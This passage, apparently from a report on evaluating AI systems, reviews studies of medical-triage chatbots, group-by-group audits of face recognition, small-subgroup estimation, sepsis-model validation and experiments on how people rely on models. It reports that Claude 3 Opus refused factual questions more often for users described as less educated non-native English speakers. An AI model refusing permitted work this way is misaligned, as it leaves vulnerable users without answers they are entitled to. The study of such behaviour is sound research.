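Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of all 11 models, but it missed 12 of the 51 urgent cases, while GPT-5.5 missed 5. GPT-5.5 raised about 18 more false alarms. It therefore did less harm at this threshold if missing an urgent case is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. With only 51 urgent cases, the gap between the two models is uncertain, and Hua and colleagues advise against reading the results as a stable ranking. (They also repeat the 51.6% figure for ChatGPT Health without mentioning the four vignettes.)

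Errors aren't always most common in the most urgent cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern. The chatbots were right about 94.4% of psychiatric emergencies but only 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. They overestimated the urgency in 763 of their 786 errors. The pattern was similar when the chatbots answered in a sentence instead of choosing a letter, so the answer format can't explain it.

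The psychiatric test was easier than real life in one respect, because a language model wrote each message to include every fact needed for the decision. The answer key may partly explain the low score on intermediate cases, since clinicians agreed less about them. But chatbots were still least accurate on these cases when the researchers used only vignettes on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed.

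Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (a rank correlation of −0.73). They put the cases in a similar order of urgency but differed in where they drew the lines between categories. A developer can therefore lower the rate of missed emergencies by making a model more cautious, without making it better at telling urgent cases from the rest. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so the rate of missed emergencies means little without the rate of false alarms.

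False alarms can also become a practical problem. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports new mothers and their families in India, uses AI to flag urgent messages for its nurses. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that an early version, tuned to miss as few emergencies as possible, found real ones faster but flagged too many other messages. Its replacement has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them, with an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. Nurses can correct each decision, so the organisation can keep measuring both kinds of error while the system is in use.

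### Results by level of risk

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided several weaknesses of the ChatGPT Health study. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots, 50 at each of three risk levels. The chatbots answered in free text. Two respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. An answer was acceptable if it was accurate and safe, mentioned the essential warning signs and did not recommend care less urgent than the patient needed.

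| Acceptable answers | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 90% | 78% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 84% | 68% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 88% | 76% | 58% | 74.0% |

All three models did worse as the risk rose. GPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all questions but 8.0% of the high-risk ones. The 8.0% is 4 questions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Together, the three models under-triaged in 15% of their answers to high-risk questions and 6% of their other answers.

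The marking rules explain some of this difference. A model can't under-triage someone who only needs to stay at home, so low-risk questions offered fewer chances for that error. High-risk answers also had to mention every essential warning sign, which made them harder to get right. High-risk questions produced 22 of the 29 major safety errors, but the definition of those errors includes under-triage of an emergency. Because of these rules, the study can't show that the models understood urgent problems less well, though the errors are just as dangerous.

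The triage studies show that a model's errors can be concentrated in the most dangerous cases, but not that they generally are. The pattern appeared in the lung questions and in ChatGPT Health's results for asthma, but not in the psychiatric emergencies or in ChatGPT Health's results for stroke. A deployer can't assume either pattern, so it has to test the emergencies its own users are likely to have.

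Severity grades are also useful outside medicine, as in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests. A law firm could decide before a test that a missed filing deadline is worse than a badly formatted citation, and then report the two kinds of error separately.

A vendor and a critic could describe GPT-5.5's answers to the lung questions very differently. If 70% of questions were low-risk, 25% moderate and 5% high-risk, as in the test of assistants A and B, 94% of its answers would be acceptable, and the vendor could advertise that figure. The critic could report that it failed 22% of high-risk questions. Both would be correct, but a reader might take the critic's figure to mean that the model missed 22% of emergencies. It under-triaged 8%, and its other unacceptable answers had different faults. Before relying on either number, a hospital should ask how many different cases it covers, in what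 mix, who decided the right answers and what form the model's answers had to take.

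## Audits by group and site

A night-line assistant may advise most callers well but misunderstand people who speak English as a second language. It may also do well at the hospital that tested it and badly at one across town. Testers have to break down the results by user group or site to find these weaknesses.

People often call a disaggregated evaluation an audit. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles and expectations, and the evaluation would be only one part of it. Most published evaluations have no such rules, so their results depend heavily on the evaluators' choices.

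### Choices behind the numbers

An evaluation's findings and credibility depend partly on who runs it. A developer can test a system before release and examine each component, but often publishes nothing. Outsiders are more credible, but they can usually observe only inputs and outputs, and they have no access to some systems.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to group people by a social category such as race or by a visible property such as skin tone. Results by skin tone don't fully show how a system treats people of different races, but recording race means asking people, copying official documents or guessing from appearance. A guess may be wrong, and it labels people without their consent. Some of the people the evaluation is meant to protect may not want their group recorded at all, because others could misuse the record.

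The choice of metric matters because different errors harm different people. If a face-recognition system guards an office, a false match may let in a thief, while a missed match locks out an employee. The same gap can also be reported in different ways. If a system misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap can be correctly described as 9 percentage points or as a tenfold difference. Error rates are often clearer than accuracy, because few readers notice a drop in accuracy from 99% to 98%, even though it doubles the number of employees locked out.

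Existing test datasets are cheap but may include few people from the relevant groups. Records from actual use reflect the model's users but often lack group labels. Collecting new data lets evaluators ask for consent and pay people, but it is expensive and creates more work for groups that are already disadvantaged.

Even good data can leave the cause of a gap unclear. A 2019 NIST test found more missed matches for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, but NIST noted that more time may have passed between the Asian people's photos. Barocas and colleagues therefore regard most well-known evaluations of this kind as exploratory. Publishing the data and code lets others check such explanations, as many researchers did after the news organisation ProPublica released its analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

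### Gender Shades

The best-known evaluation by group is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The 2017 tests used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen so that men and women, and darker and lighter skin, were all well represented. A dermatologist provided the final skin-type labels.

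| Company | Accuracy, all faces | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces in the test but accounted for 61–72% of the errors. Reporting results separately by sex and by skin type would have hidden part of this disparity. For example, Face++ had a 16.5% error rate on darker faces overall but was almost perfect on darker men.

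Earlier tests could easily have missed the problem. In IJB-A, a US government set of face photos, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If each group's error rate stayed the same, a test with that mix would raise Microsoft's measured accuracy from 93.7% to about 97.8% and IBM's from 87.9% to 94.9%.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs explained the gaps. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, yet Microsoft's software got 23.8% of the darker women wrong and made no errors on anyone else, so photo quality is an unlikely explanation. The study can't show that skin colour itself caused the errors, because it did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses, and darker skin may go together with facial features that were rare in the training data.

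According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the companies had addressed the gaps, and one of the three later stopped developing face software. The 2018 error rates therefore show what an average can hide, but they aren't evidence of how current products perform.

### Face recognition and the matching threshold

Face recognition is a different task from gender classification. The software compares two photos, gives them a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

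Operators of face recognition systems normally use one match threshold for everybody, because the system can't adjust it to the person in the photo. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that the same threshold can give two groups different error rates. If the software tends to score different people in one group as more alike, that group will get more false matches. It may also get fewer missed matches, so which group is worse off depends on how the system is used. At a sports arena, for example, a false match can get an innocent person thrown out.

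In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups, and it still publishes results for new algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes a test of how well algorithms compare two photos. The test sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match, then reports the best and worst rates across groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. Better photography, such as proper lighting for dark skin, can reduce missed matches. It does much less to reduce false matches, which occur even with excellent photos and may come from training data that included too few people from a group.

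Differences between groups can be very large when the software searches a whole database. NIST measures how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. In the examples it highlights, this rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. In another case it cites, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women, so a buyer can avoid the worst gaps by choosing a different algorithm.

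The ratios partly reflect who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. NIST's database has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, then per comparison the 200-fold gap shrinks to roughly 60-fold and the 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold. A police force with a different database would see different ratios, and NIST warns against generalising from its own.

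The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which tests face recognition for the police, also found that group differences depend on the threshold. Its 2023 study of live face recognition, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds Black people received a disproportionate share of the false matches. The result at 0.6 is limited evidence of equality because false matches were so rare. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the false-match rate was about 1 in 6,000, so 60,000 passers-by would produce only about ten false matches, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

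A later NPL test, which the UK government published in December 2025, examined the software that police used to search their national database of custody photos. At one threshold, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% figure is also a misleading average, because the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Guardian reported that a higher threshold, which reduced the disparity, also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and that police forces objected.

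The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from false matches in the United States as of March 2026. Like the incident reports about AI agents, this count doesn't give a rate. The Federation also describes how US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

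### Groups too small to measure

NIST has photos of more than 650,000 people to search for, but most evaluators have far fewer. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and sex produces 32 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 25 patients.

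Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people most at risk. An alternative is to borrow information from the other groups. The simplest methods pull each group's raw result toward the overall average, and pull small groups hardest. In one standard version, called empirical Bayes,

$$\text{estimate}=\text{average}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,(\text{raw result}-\text{average}),$$

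where $n$ is the group's size, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result and $\tau^2$ is how much true performance varies between groups. Take an assistant with an average accuracy of 90% whose true accuracy typically varies by about 5 points between groups. If it gets 3 of 6 callers right in one group, the estimate for that group is 84%, because six callers are weak evidence. If it gets 300 of 600 right, the estimate is 52%.

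Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, also takes into account which groups resemble each other. It estimates the 6 Hispanic women over 80 partly from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. For each group $a$ with raw result $Z_a$, the model predicts $\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a$, where $\phi_a$ describes the group's race, age, sex and medical history and also includes an indicator for that exact group. The method picks the coefficients that minimise

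$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to the raw results, especially for large groups, whose variance $\sigma_a^2$ is small. The second penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ the method returns the raw results, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives every group the same estimate. The researchers choose a value in between by checking predictions against data they held back.

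To test the method, they trained a simple model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its results on about 74,000 admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its margins of error were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. However, empirical Bayes and another simple method were about as accurate, so most of the benefit came from sharing information across groups, rather than from the particular method. The regression's main advantage is its established way to calculate margins of error.

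Borrowing can mislead when a small group really is different. If the assistant's true accuracy for the six callers' group were 50%, the 84% estimate would hide a serious failure. An evaluator should also report the group's size and raw result, and collect more cases if an error there could do serious harm. A test can also miss a real difference when samples are small. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in how often their model missed patients who would return, which they attribute to small samples.

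### What equal and unequal scores can hide

Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of callers who describe their symptoms clearly and 70% of those who describe them vaguely, whatever their first language. If 80% of native English speakers and 40% of other callers give clear descriptions, its accuracy is 90% for the first group and 80% for the second. The gap comes entirely from how often each group describes symptoms clearly.

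Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this problem is general. Even the best possible model will usually score differently across groups if their cases differ, and more data won't remove the gap. They propose a controlled comparison to accompany the ordinary one:

$$T_a=\text{score for group }a-\text{score for everyone, reweighted to group }a\text{'s mix of cases}.$$

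For the callers who speak English as a second language, both terms are 80%, so $T_a$ is zero. If older callers also get 80% accuracy, although 80% of them describe their symptoms clearly, the assistant is about 10 points less accurate for them than we would expect from their descriptions. Two groups can therefore have equal scores even though the model works worse for one of them.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, dividing people by race and ethnicity. Differences in the information about each person explained much of the variation in scores for a model predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not for one predicting who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same facts had different implications for insurance coverage in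 different groups.

A model can still be at fault when this comparison gives a zero. The assistant might do badly on vague descriptions because its developer trained it on too few of them, and controlling for vagueness would hide that fault. The callers also still get wrong advice 20% of the time, even if the gap is explained. As Herlihy and colleagues note about audio quality in speech recognition, knowing the cause of a gap helps people fix it but doesn't make it less harmful.

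The comparison also can't correct for people missing from the data. If a hospital checks the assistant's advice only for callers who later came in, it will miss those who stayed at home because of bad advice. If this happens more in one group, both the ordinary and the controlled scores could look fine. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to state their assumptions about how people came to be in the data, because the data alone may not reveal the problem.

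### A sepsis model at different hospitals

A hospital's patients, records and routines can differ from those at the sites where a developer tested a model. A well-known example is Epic's tool for warning staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't.

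*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

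The lower figure is partly due to a stricter test. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. But a warning is much less useful once doctors have started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool did little better than chance, if at all, when only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted. Some of the tool's apparent accuracy therefore came from records of the doctors' own actions.

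Performance also varied between hospitals when it was measured the same way. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one US network. The tool tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses, the hospitals that might have needed it most. Epic revised the tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use, so these results don't describe the newer version.

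### Weak subsets that nobody labelled

Testing a model at a new hospital gives a new average, which can also hide failures. Models that do better at the first site usually do better at the second too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the second site's data where models that do better at the first site do worse.

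Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on data from the first site and measure their accuracy there.
2. Run them all on the second site's data and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size in which the models that did best at the first site do worst. The search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to make the correlation as negative as possible.
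4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the study reports the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Data from the new site or setting | All cases | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
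| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The wildlife photos show how such a subset can arise without anyone having labelled it. The researchers trained the models on photos from automatic cameras in some locations and tested them on photos from another. The selected photos include partly hidden bobcats in infrared, while the excluded ones include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, like those in the training data. A model that relies on daylight and a clear view may do very well at the training locations and fail on the selected photos. An audit that uses a fixed list of categories could miss this failure if nobody had thought to include "partly hidden at night".

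In the X-ray result, the correlation was −0.60 in 77% of the cases but 0.86 over all of them. An invented example shows how both can be true. Model 1 is better than Model 2 at the first hospital. At the second, the selected patients are 77% of the total, and Model 1 scores 70% on them while Model 2 scores 72%. On the rest, Model 1 scores 95% and Model 2 scores 70%. Model 1 scores higher overall, 76% to 72%, because its 25-point lead on the rest outweighs its 2-point deficit on the selected patients.

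The correlation in this example indicates which models tend to do worse, but not by how much. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 is a weak reversal. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the better of two randomly chosen models at the first site would still be better in the subset about 40% of the time, or about 30% with a correlation of −0.60. Either figure is a good reason not to choose a model by its original score, but neither implies that the best model at the first site would be the worst in the subset.

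Fairly strong checks suggest that the reversal is not just a result of searching for one. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected cases are not just difficult or mislabelled. The X-ray reversal also appeared, though more weakly, in model designs that the search had never used. However, the checks used new models on the same cases and did not include new patients.

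It is harder to say what the selected cases have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart. But 68% of the selected X-rays had a label for one group of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61% of all the X-rays, so sending those patients to a doctor would remove only part of the risk. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the subsets, but got inconsistent answers.

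The reversal did not appear in general-purpose models that read images and text and had no special training for the task, where correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove such models are safe, since the models may have seen the test images in training. A hospital with one purchased model can't repeat the search, which needs hundreds of models, but it can use the published subsets or look for common features among its model's errors.

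### Dialect and writing style

Speech recognition provides some of the clearest evidence of differences by dialect. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Herlihy and colleagues re-analysed the data, in which 4,282 recordings came from only 105 people. Treating every recording as independent suggested that race and gender together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. With one average per speaker, that evidence disappeared, but the separate differences by race and gender remained.

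Text also contains clues about its writer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways without altering the medical facts. For example, they added typos, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language, or removed references to gender. Four language models, including GPT-4, then decided whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as a test. The changes made the models 7–9% more likely to recommend managing at home. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, and differences persisted when the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

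This is worse than ordinary inconsistency because the direction of the change risks under-triage. Anxious patients may write in an uncertain tone, and people with limited English may make more typos, so the effect could fall mainly on groups who already struggle to get care. The study used artificially altered messages and models that are now old, so its percentages may not hold for real patients or current systems.

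Users' descriptions of themselves can also affect whether a model answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short user biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from that year, declined to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The questions were the same, so a different mix of questions can't explain the gap.

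Experiments like these avoid part of the privacy problem. A hospital can rewrite its test messages with typos, hesitant phrasing or a second-language speaker's grammar, and compare the model's advice, without recording anyone's ethnicity. It would still need help from people in those groups to learn whether the rewritten messages resemble what its callers actually write.

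## Experiments with people who rely on models

A hospital can test an assistant by sending it a well-chosen message and marking the reply, but nobody has to act on that reply. A real caller to the night line decides which symptoms to mention, reads the advice and then chooses whether to go to hospital. The caller may leave out a symptom, misunderstand the advice or not follow it, so a model that does well on the test can still fail to help. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to give models to people and score what the people decide.

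### A randomised study of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve.

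Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

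When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds, which implies a rate a little under one half.

For level of care, by contrast, the models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and the participants in about 43%. The control group and those who used a model did not differ significantly. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

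The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the larger one, but the marking rule may exaggerate it. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer answers had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Level of care is a fairer comparison because it has one right answer, and it matters more for what happens to a patient. Accuracy on level of care fell by about 13 points on average, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

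The chatbots made people worse at naming conditions but neither helped nor hurt their choice of care, so Bean and colleagues overgeneralized when they wrote, in a summary for the public, that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. But people were only part of the problem, because the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time even without a user.

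In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers this study together with the one of ChatGPT Health and concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The randomised study only partly supports this advice, because it gives no reason to think that people who went back to a search engine would choose the right level of care more often.

### Where the right answers were lost

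The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the answers went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

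On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition was about 26 points lower in conversation than when the models worked alone, and it fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. Command R+ was the weakest model alone but had the highest rate in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

Users' incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

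The models made mistakes of their own. One advised a user to call a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

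*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests the same thing. Physicians and laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The study included only five physicians and ten laypeople, so this evidence is tentative.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

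Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests that a hospital might use to predict such results. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. Each question mentioned a condition relevant to one of the ten scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the exam scores are rough, because only 6 questions were about tinnitus and only 10 were about bleeding around the brain.

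They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their choices also varied too little, with either all ten simulated patients or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Where simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 points better on a scenario, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real users' results.

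A better simulation might predict more, but other evidence suggests that it is hard to build. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six language models imitate 391 real people who had changed or kept their opinions after reading online comments. None of the models reproduced the people's starting opinions. When the models started from opinions they had generated, none matched how the people's opinions changed. Giving the models details about each person's background and personality did not consistently help.

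*ChatBench* (2025) found the same problem outside medicine. It had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, in conversation with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy alone failed to predict the accuracy of people using it.

### Newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026. An early version of the Macquarie University study, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026), covered newer models and patient-style messages but involved no human users.

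The best recent evidence concerns the first loss, incomplete descriptions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots and had them discuss their own symptoms. One chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash with little instruction, which left users to decide what to say. The other four asked users for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that some users said a clinician had given them. The four interviewing chatbots included the right diagnosis among their first five suggestions 72–78% of the time, and each did significantly better than the basic one.

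An assistant that asks questions can therefore recover much of what callers forget to say. But the study did not measure what users understood or did next, and users given a list of five diagnoses still face the choice that the UK participants got wrong. The hospital would need to test whether its callers go to the right place for care.

### What people infer from one answer

People also decide which questions to give a model in the first place. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they make this decision. A user sees a model answer one question and infers what else it can do, which the researchers call the human generalization function. If $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of requests that are question $x$ when people use model $f$, and $t(x,f)$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, then the accuracy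 that users experience is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f).$$

This is again a weighted average, but the weights now depend on the model, so a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it nothing else. They always get right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. Its users see it solve an advanced problem and trust it with all three kinds of problem. If they ask equal numbers of each, they get right answers two-thirds of the time.

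To see how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable, and a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their minds.

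The researchers used these judgments to train a small language model that estimates people's beliefs, then compared the beliefs with the actual results of eight models. Let $b$ be the estimated belief that a model will get a question right, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each question earns

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $\alpha$ is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. The researchers divide the total by the highest that the model could have earned. With $\alpha=1$, a sensible user delegates a question when at least 50% sure of the model, and with $\alpha=99$ only when at least 99% sure.

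| Confidence a user needs | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people are overconfident in them.

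The figures support a narrower claim, because the gap at 99% is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. They gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 perhaps one or two points higher. The score also doesn't account for how many questions each model got wrong. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, people who delegated in proportion to their beliefs would give GPT-4 about 12 questions it would get wrong and Alpaca about 37.

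All eight models in the study are now obsolete, and there seems to be no direct repeat with later ones. People's expectations may also have changed as they gained experience. The study is still useful for its account of why a strong general impression can mislead. In one example, people saw Llama-2 correctly identify which position Claire was playing in a football puzzle. This made them more confident that it would get Alice's position right in a nearly identical puzzle, but it answered that one incorrectly.

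### How a stated accuracy changes trust

People also generalise from a published score. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed dates would want to meet again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some of them that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and gave the others no accuracy figure.

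The researchers built four models that were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate on a set of 500 people. They showed participants 40 cases on which all four models agreed, so everyone saw the same predictions and every accuracy label was true. Participants followed the model more often when they believed it was 90% or 95% accurate. A figure of 60% or 70% had much the same effect as no figure.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The stated figure still had an effect after that, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction, down from 6.1%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence of how people behave when their health is at stake.

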